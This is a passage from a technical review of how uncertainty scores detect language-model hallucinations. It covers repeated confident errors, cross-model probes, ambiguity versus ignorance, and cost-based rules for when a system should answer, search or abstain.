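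All three models in the study date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current models. Wang and Zhang tested newer models, such as GPT-5-mini, and the best method still varied with the model and dataset. Semantic entropy averaged 0.76 on their open-ended questions and 0.68 on Agnimo and colleagues' short answers, but the questions also differed. Wang and Zhang did not test refusals or long texts.

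Checking a score on a new model and task does not take many labels. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.07. This sample is large enough to distinguish the score from chance, or from answer length if length has an AUROC near 0.5, but too small to choose between scores with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.74.

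## Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Scores that compare a model's samples miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, but other scores may catch some of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different scores detect such errors.

They had a model answer each question at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token, and had a judge compare the answer with a reference. If the answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

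Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on SciQ and TriviaQA for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The self-consistent errors need not be on the same questions, since a larger model may correct some of them but repeat one wrong answer to questions where a smaller model's answers varied.

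The detection comparison uses a separate test set for each kind of error, with equal numbers of wrong answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over both datasets and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
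| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Probe scores dropped much less on self-consistent errors. But the probes in the first column were trained on sets in which every error was self-consistent, and building such a set requires drawing 15 extra answers to each question the model gets wrong.

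### How much the definition explains

The definition guarantees much of the result for semantic entropy, because it selects errors with no spread. Discrete semantic entropy gives all of them a score of 0. If a share $c$ of the correct answers is also unanimous, those tie with the errors and all other correct answers score higher, so

$$AUROC = \frac{c}{2}.$$

If 80% of correct answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.40, and it can never exceed 0.5. Some measured values were slightly higher, probably because Tan and colleagues used an older version of the score that does not always assign exactly 0 to a single group. The lower results for P(True) and probes are more informative because neither method measures spread.

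The sampling temperature also affects which errors count as self-consistent. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is then 21%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.988 and the chance of 15 identical wrong answers to 83%. Some self-consistent errors would therefore vary at a higher temperature.

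Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to measure how much of the difficulty remains without this circularity. They took three answers per question from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and counted an error as repeated if at least two answers agreed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. Disagreement among the samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and other errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96.

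Darshan and colleagues then kept the same two groups of errors but scored them by how much the full responses differed in their words or embeddings. The gap in AUROC between the groups shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some circularity remains, because responses that give the same answer also tend to share words.

A stricter test used the study's two diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. The classifier's input was a record of how one response formed, without the other samples. For one model, LLaDA, the AUROC was still about 0.1 lower on repeated errors. For the other, Dream, it was also lower on all three datasets, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect, but the classifier still did better than chance on them, with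 an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. The two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, got 347 of the same questions wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17.

### A second model reads the answer

Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement separated right from wrong best when one model's answers barely varied. Tan and colleagues combine this idea with probes. In their cross-model probe, a second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. One probe scores the first model's hidden states and another scores the verifier's. The final score is a weighted average,

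$$s = (1 - \lambda) \, s_{model} + \lambda \, s_{verifier},$$

with the weight $\lambda$ chosen on held-out questions.

Adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. Across the four models and two datasets, the average rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were trained on the other dataset, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The method needs one extra pass through the verifier for each answer, which takes much less compute than sampling from several models.

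The choice of weight shows where the improvement comes from. In the next table, the verifiers read Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, and all the errors are self-consistent. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight on verifier | AUROC, verifier only | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
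| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the method did not use the first model's hidden states. With Llama-3.1-70B, those states added only 0.005. Most of the gain from a large verifier therefore comes from having a stronger model check the answer, which raises the old objection that the stronger model could answer the question itself. Tan and colleagues did not compare the probe with the stronger model's own answers.

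The results with small verifiers are better evidence that checking with a different model helps. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own probe, but the two together did better than either alone. Qwen2.5-14B also improved detection of Mistral-12B's errors on SciQ from 0.77 to 0.85, though the two models are similar in size.

Tan and colleagues motivate the method with the finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. That figure depends partly on how many of these questions Llama got right. If Llama was wrong on a fifth of them, for instance, it repeated Qwen's error in about half of those cases. The 9.6% therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with studies of multiple-choice questions, in which two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time.

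When models do share an error, one may mark the other's wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. They found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

### Errors on questions that a model can answer

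A model may repeat an error even though it can give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To test whether a model could answer a question correctly, they gave it three worked examples and the question, then generated one answer at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. The model passed only if all six matched the reference answer exactly.

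The researchers then asked the same question with a different introduction. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test, and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model's most probable answer was now wrong, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain by these thresholds.

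This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because any imperfect score puts some errors on the wrong side of its threshold. The overlap between the errors under the two introductions is stronger evidence. With token probability as the measure, 27% of the TriviaQA questions on which Llama-3.1-8B made a high-certainty error under at least one introduction had such errors under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%.

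The Alice and Bob text also describes Alice as the smarter student and says that Bob, who answers, only needs to pass, so a wrong answer may simply fit his role. The later paper *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore added neutral introductions and ones that told the model to be accurate. Even when told to be truthful, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 4 to 12% of the questions they had earlier answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

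With neutral introductions, models made 9 to 43% of these errors with certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Such errors occur on a small share of all the questions that a model can answer. For Mistral-7B, with certainty measured by token probability, the share is roughly 1% on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions.

*HACK* divides errors by knowledge and by certainty, which gives four groups:

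| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passed the knowledge test** | Right answer available but not used | Hesitation between answers |
| **Model failed all six attempts** | Learned falsehood or confident guess | Uncertain guess |

To check the knowledge labels, the researchers tried to correct the errors by steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it answers. The vector was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known facts but only 5 to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed six times. This gap suggests that the labels capture a real distinction, though steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected.

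Scores based on sampling and entropy worked well on errors in general but poorly on confident errors about known facts, partly because these errors were selected for low uncertainty. Linear probes did better, and did best when the researchers added more examples of these errors to the training data.

Different models also tend to fail on different known facts. When two models could both answer a question but at least one got it wrong, both got it wrong only 9 to 16% of the time. This overlap is still higher than chance. If each model failed independently on 10% of the questions, the overlap would be about 5%.

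### Missing facts, learned falsehoods and unused knowledge

Suppose three models answer Sydney every time they are asked for Australia's capital. The first has learned nothing about the capital and always guesses the largest city. The second learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital. The third has learned that the capital is Canberra, but it answers Sydney because the question mentions the Opera House. Their samples look identical, but the errors have different causes, so a score that detects one may miss another.

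| Score based on | Missing fact | Learned falsehood | Known fact not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's repeated answers | Works if its guesses vary | Fails if the belief is firm | Works if rewording or reasoning brings out the right answer |
| Other models | Works if they know the fact or guess differently | Works unless they learned the same falsehood | Works if the same wording does not mislead them |
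| Uncertainty over weights | Works if the posterior covers pretraining | Works only if the training text left the matter open | May work if small changes to the weights restore the right answer |
| Probe | May recognise an unfamiliar subject | Has only indirect clues, such as the topic | May find traces of the right answer |

A learned falsehood is the hardest of the three to detect. If the training text supports a false statement as consistently as it supports true ones, the model may contain nothing that marks the statement as false. Comparison with other models can expose a falsehood that only one model learned, but all of them may have learned a popular misconception, in which case only outside evidence can expose it.

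Rewording the question can help identify the cause of an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried up to 30 paraphrases of each question, different instructions and different sampling settings. If any version produced the correct answer, they concluded that the model had access to the fact. They call errors that no version corrects "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, answers that change at random. In Kim, Gal and colleagues' tests of 14 existing methods, signals from inside the model were more informative about these persistent errors than signals from its output.

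The test can overestimate what a model knows, because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time has a 79% chance of at least one correct answer in 30 independent attempts. The test can also miss a fact the model knows, because a better paraphrase might bring it out when the first 30 did not.

A model may keep making an error because it lacks a fact or because it has learned a falsehood. Comparing its wrong answers across rewordings of the question helps to tell which, since a learned falsehood should produce the same answer every time, while a guess may change. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, persisted across prompts. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, varied much more, as one would expect if the models were guessing. But a model can also guess consistently, for example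 by always naming the largest city, and its errors would then look like learned falsehoods.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a more targeted way to change the question when a model knows a fact but fails to use it. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, they asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton even though the second clue rules him out, perhaps because it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with him than with Stewart.

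One method removes the keyword that most influences the model's choice of answer, then measures how the remaining keywords affect that choice. Removing a misleading keyword can lead the model from a wrong answer to the right one, while removing a keyword that supported a right answer tends to leave the model without a clear answer. A classifier trained on these effects reached an AUROC of 0.910 with Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists where a separate test had shown that the model had learned the facts. This compares with 0.518 for semantic entropy and 0.730 for the best classifier of internal states. The keyword method needs a second candidate answer and many runs of the model.

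Tong and colleagues also match causes of error to kinds of detector, but the support for these matches is mixed. They attribute 48% of errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, for which they recommend checking outside evidence. But on that dataset, the keyword method scored 0.949 and the best evidence checker scored 0.823.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, offer a reason why even a learned falsehood might leave a trace in one model. They suggest that many different texts support a true fact, so the model's prediction of it survives small changes to the weights. A falsehood memorised from a few texts should be more fragile. Their method adds noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient, which shows how the last layer's weights would have to change to make the answer more probable. With $g$ for the gradient without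 noise and $g'$ for the one with noise, the score is

$$S = \lVert g \rVert \, \bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr).$$

The test used questions where Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gave highly consistent answers, right or wrong. The score's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, the highest of the seven scores on all three datasets. But the lead was sometimes tiny. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.766, against 0.761 for discrete semantic entropy. The entropy result shows that these answers were not completely uniform.

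The signal may also partly reflect ordinary confidence. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of $-\ln p$ with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$, so $\lVert g \rVert$ tends to be larger for less probable answers. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the score may also flag true facts that the model has rarely seen. The theory is of little help with popular misconceptions, because many texts support them.

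How common each cause is depends on the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation. A model might, for example, be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that venue.

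Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about 25 to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning let models optimised for it recover 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of facts that had not passed the storage test. The strongest models therefore seem to fail more often because they cannot recall a stored fact than because they never stored it, at least for subjects covered by Wikipedia. The study did not measure how confident the wrong answers were, so the share of confident errors caused by failed recall remains unknown.

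## Whether ignorance can be told apart from ambiguity

A model that repeats a false answer gets a low uncertainty score. A model can also get a high score without making an error if the question is ambiguous or has several correct answers.

The source of the uncertainty also affects what a system should do. If the model lacks a fact, the system can search for evidence or abstain. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?" A search will find 2003 for the British series and 2013 for the American one, so the system has to ask which one the user means or give both dates. If a user asks for a river in France, the model can name any one. An uncertainty score may be equally high in all three cases.

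### Why spread stops indicating error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why entropy works on questions with one correct answer and fails on others. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers to a question, grouped by meaning, and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

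The epistemic term is the gap between the model's distribution over answers and the true distribution. If only one answer, $y^*$, is correct, the aleatoric term is zero and the gap is $-\ln p(y^*)$.

In that case, high entropy guarantees a gap. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.80, so the gap is at least $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$ nats, whichever answer is correct.

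Low entropy gives only a probabilistic guarantee that the model is right, and the strength of that guarantee depends on how good the model is overall. Suppose the average gap is 0.3 nats and the model's entropy is below 0.2 nats on 70% of questions. Tomov and colleagues' bound then implies that the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.95 or more on at least 86% of those low-entropy questions, but it could be confidently wrong on all of the other 14%.

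The result for high entropy extends to ensembles. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so if the mutual information is high, that entropy and the gap must be high too.

These guarantees no longer hold when several answers are correct. Only Larry Page is a correct answer to "Who was Google's first chief executive?", but Page and Sergey Brin are equally good answers to "Name a founder of Google". The true distribution for the second question therefore gives each founder a probability of one half.

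| Model's probabilities, Page / Brin | Entropy | Gap, first chief executive | Gap, a founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.06 | 4.61 | 1.61 |

An even split of probability between two names reflects ignorance when the question asks for the chief executive, but matches the true distribution when it asks for a founder. Ensembles have the same problem. If one model always answers Page and another always answers Brin, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers, even though the average of their predictions matches the true distribution.

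Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can tell ignorance from ambiguity. Whatever the model predicts, the true distribution might match the prediction, which makes the gap between them zero. But the only correct answer might instead be the one the model considers least likely. With $K$ possible answers, that one has a predicted probability of at most $1/K$, so the gap is at least $\ln K$.

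The proof does not rule out using other information, such as the wording of the question. "Name a founder" indicates that more than one answer may be correct. The proof also does not cover probes, which use hidden states rather than answer probabilities.

### Questions with reference distributions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They started from MAQA, a dataset whose questions have lists of correct answers, and AmbigQA, a set of Google search questions, many of which people had marked as ambiguous. For each question, they searched English Wikipedia for passages that mention the question's keywords and one of the answers, then used an entailment model to check that the passage stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and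 0.33. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

The measure is concordance, the probability that a score correctly orders two questions by the size of the gap. As with AUROC, random scores would get 0.5. The table shows averages over the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ensemble combines the three models.

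| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the best answer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The ensemble was best on TriviaQA, which Tomov and colleagues treat as having one correct answer per question, but no better than chance on MAQA\*. Iterative prompting did little better, although its inventors designed it for questions with several correct answers. The probes, which Tomov and colleagues trained to predict the gap from the hidden state at the end of the question, also did worse on MAQA\*. Some signal remained, though, since probes that only had to separate large gaps from small ones still reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 there.

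The contrast was stronger in larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the answers, so the spread of their answers still reflects ignorance.

A model can have a large gap in this test without hallucinating. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, and Wikipedia mentions them about equally often. A model that always says "oxygen" is never wrong, yet its gap is about 2.2 nats. The instruction-tuned models usually had an entropy of zero too, even on questions with several answers. The low concordance therefore shows that the scores fail to track distance from a reference distribution, but not how well they detect false answers.

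### One topic, three kinds of question

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, did measure whether answers were wrong. They built 539 sets of three questions, each set on a single topic and with similar answer lengths, so that differences between scores would not simply reflect the subject or format. GPT-5 rewrote questions from MAQA, and people checked and corrected the results:

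- A question with several correct answers asks for any one of them, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- A single-answer question adds a detail that leaves only one of those answers correct.
- An ambiguous question removes the detail that the single-answer question needs, often by replacing a name with a vague description.

They tested 16 scores on four open models and GPT-4.1. They counted a reply to an ambiguous question as correct only if it asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. The table shows the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over the five models.

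| Score | Single answer | Several correct answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| CoCoA | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every score got worse when several answers were correct, but far less than the near-chance results on MAQA\* might suggest. Semantic entropy kept about 73% of its PRR. Different error rates are unlikely to explain the drop, because the models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with a single answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) also cites earlier work by MAQA's creators, which found that entropy and consistency remained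 useful with several correct answers.

Goloburda and colleagues found that questions with several correct answers and ambiguous questions distort uncertainty scores in opposite directions. If a question has $N$ equally good answers, even a perfect model can give each a probability of only $1/N$, so a correct answer gets a score of $\ln N$ and looks like an error. With an ambiguous question, the model tends to settle on one interpretation and answer confidently, so its scores are lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A stricter threshold would catch more of the ambiguous questions but also reject more correct answers to questions with several correct answers.

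A model's stated confidence worked much better for some models than for others. On single-answer questions, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. When ambiguous questions were included, it was the best score for two of the open models, which suggests that some models can recognise a missing detail even if they don't ask about it.

### Telling the error detector about ambiguity

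If ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores, one remedy is to estimate it separately and interpret the scores accordingly. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones. A separate classifier estimates the probability $a$ that a question is ambiguous, and the prediction is

$$c = (1 - a) \, E_{clear} + a \, E_{ambiguous},$$

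where the two $E$ terms are the networks' outputs. They also tried a simpler method that uses one network for all questions and adjusts its output in proportion to $a$.

The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B with the two-network method. "True labels" means that the system was told whether each question was ambiguous.

| Input to the error detector | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | True labels |
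|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Six scores combined, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Six scores combined, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The six scores include semantic entropy, CoCoA and iterative prompting. The TriviaQA labels came from a language model rather than from people.

Predicted ambiguity helped semantic entropy more than the true labels did, perhaps because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest. The ambiguity classifier may also draw on other features of the model's answers, some of which may predict errors directly. That would fit the results with all the scores combined, where true labels added only 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. The researchers chose their settings for these two datasets on the same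 questions they used to report results, so the gains may be overstated.

One example is the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256 and 21 can be correct, because the difficulty stops rising after level 21. A detector based on semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error, and adding the ambiguity signal reduced this to almost zero. But the classifier estimated a 53% chance that this question was ambiguous and a 44% chance for "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", so it barely distinguished the two. Across the five models, the classifier's AUROC for detecting ambiguity was about 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

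### Averaging over clarified questions

Another approach is to resolve the ambiguity and see how much uncertainty remains. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarified versions of a question. The model under test answers each version several times. If $C$ is the clarification and $Y$ the answer, the entropy of all the answers together splits into

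$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C \, H(Y \mid x, C)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

Disagreement in an ensemble usually indicates ignorance, because the models differ while the question stays the same. When one model answers several versions of a question, disagreement between the answers indicates ambiguity instead.

For example, "Who has won the most World Series?" could refer to a team or a player. Suppose a model always answers "the Yankees" for the team, but for the player it splits its answers equally between Yogi Berra, who is correct, and Joe DiMaggio. If the two readings are equally likely, the total entropy is 1.04 nats. The average entropy within each reading is $(0 + 0.69)/2 \approx 0.35$, and the remaining 0.69 comes from ambiguity.

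Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions. The ambiguity term separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. It reached 0.898 with the dataset's own clarifications, so much of the difficulty is in generating the right interpretations.

The method assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Name a river in France" needs no clarification, so if a model names ten different rivers equally often, the formula attributes all 2.30 nats to ignorance. Clarification therefore doesn't solve the problem that Tomov and colleagues describe.

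*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarifications but replaces groups of answers with graded similarities, much as kernel language entropy does. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications, and the model answers each one ten times. For each clarification, the method computes an entropy from the similarities between the answers' embeddings. The average of these entropies measures ignorance. The same calculation on all the answers together gives the total uncertainty, and the total minus the average measures ambiguity.

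The table shows the AUROC for detecting ambiguity. Hou and colleagues used ChatGPT to make AmbigInst, a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities.

| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarification ensemble | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral decomposition | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

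Spectral decomposition was clearly better on AmbigInst. On AmbigQA, its lead for Llama 4 was too small to mean much with 200 questions. Its total uncertainty score also detected wrong answers on TriviaQA better than semantic entropy did (for Phi-4, an AUROC of 0.919 against 0.847), but it used up to 100 answers per question instead of ten. Walha and colleagues did not test the ignorance term by itself in the main paper, although a system would need that term to decide when to search for evidence.

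### Ignorance in the ambiguity estimate

Both methods infer ambiguity from the model's answers, which also depend on what the model has learned. If a model has learned only when the American version of The Office ended, it may answer 2013 for the British one too. The answers then agree, and the ambiguity term is zero even though the question has two meanings. A model that hasn't learned the right answer may also give different answers to two equivalent wordings, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

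Nahum and colleagues tested this by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, larger models detected ambiguity better than smaller ones from the same family, by up to 4.2 percentage points of AUROC. The ambiguity and ignorance terms were also correlated, at up to about 0.5 in some settings. The correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of model size, because obscure questions may be both harder and more ambiguous.

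Their alternative measures ambiguity without using answers. A model writes clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, estimates how likely each meaning is and computes the entropy of the meanings. The method's AUROC averaged 0.633 across AmbigQA, questions about images and requests for database queries, compared with 0.609 for the better of the two answer-based methods, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. On AmbigQA alone, the two approaches were about equal. The method does not estimate ignorance, so a system would still need a separate score for that, and an AUROC of 0.633 means that it often misjudges ambiguity.

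### Agents that can ask

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic does not suit systems that can talk to a user. Suppose someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. More knowledge can't settle the answer from the question alone, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But if the agent plans to ask which country the user means, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it becomes irreducible again.

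In the World Series example, the ambiguity term of 0.69 nats is exactly how much the entropy would fall, on average, if the user said which version they meant. Clarification ensembles classify this uncertainty as aleatoric, or irreducible, even though asking the user which version they meant would remove it.

Kirchhof and colleagues also point out that researchers disagree about the definitions. A learner might have narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain the answer is yes and the other certain it is no. Mutual information puts its epistemic uncertainty at the maximum, while a definition based on how many models remain plausible puts it near the minimum. They also cite experiments with image classifiers in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so separating them added little information in practice.

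They propose that researchers study *underspecification*, meaning missing details or an unclear task, as a problem of its own. Agents should learn which follow-up questions are worth asking, since too many will annoy users and some users won't know the answer. Agents should also explain in words which possibilities remain and what information would decide between them. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for research to move from single questions to interactive tasks.

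Researchers who still separate ignorance from ambiguity reply that the distinction helps a system decide what to do. Nahum and colleagues define ambiguity relative to the question as the user wrote it, and use it to decide when to ask for clarification. On this view, it doesn't matter that the label may change after the user replies, because the system has to choose its next step before then. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label, and that numerical scores suit automated decisions such as abstention. They ask researchers to define each term and state its purpose.

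Goloburda and colleagues separate missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and multiple correct answers because each calls for a different response, and they do not try to fit all three into the aleatoric–epistemic division. This avoids much of the argument over definitions, but a system still has to recognise which case it faces. Letting the model inspect its own samples may help. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that, by default, six models rarely asked for clarification or abstained. When the researchers showed each model a set of its own sampled answers and had it reason about them before replying, its choices reflected its uncertainty better and its question answering improved.

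## Whether better detection leads to better decisions

A better uncertainty score helps only if it changes what the system does. Some gains in AUROC change no decisions, and a model may still give an unsupported answer after it detects a problem.

### What each action costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 5, an abstention costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, showing it costs $5p$ on average, while abstaining always costs 1. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

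$$5p > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.2.$$

In general, a system should abstain when the chance of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. If abstaining has a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer has a penalty of 50, the threshold is 2%. The rule works only with calibrated probabilities.

Retrieval has its own cost, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the passages are misleading. Suppose a search costs $r$, repairs a share $g$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of right ones. The average cost of searching and then answering is

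$$r + 5\,\bigl[\,p(1-g) + (1-p)h\,\bigr].$$

With $r = 0.2$, $g = 0.6$ and $h = 0.05$, this equals $0.45 + 1.75p$. Searching is then better than answering directly if $p$ is above 0.14, and better than abstaining if $p$ is below 0.31. So the system should answer directly when $p$ is below 0.14, search when it is between 0.14 and 0.31, and abstain when it is above 0.31.

These limits depend heavily on the quality of the search. If it repaired 80% of errors, searching would be worthwhile up to a $p$ of 0.73. If it repaired 60% but spoiled 15% of right answers instead of 5%, searching would never have the lowest expected loss. An uncertainty score estimates only $p$, whereas $g$ and $h$ may vary by question. On an obscure topic, for instance, the model may be likely to err and the search may find nothing useful. The formula also leaves out the option of computing a new score after the search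 and abstaining if the evidence did not help.

### Gains in AUROC that change no decision

Suppose a model gets 32 of 100 questions wrong. Score A sorts the questions into a low-risk and a high-risk group. Scores B and C each split the high-risk group in two, but in different places. The system uses the costs above, without retrieval, and answers the questions in every group whose error rate is below 20%.

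| Score | Errors / questions in each group | AUROC | Questions answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/50, 30/50 | 0.82 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 2/50, 10/25, 20/25 | 0.88 | 50 | 60 |
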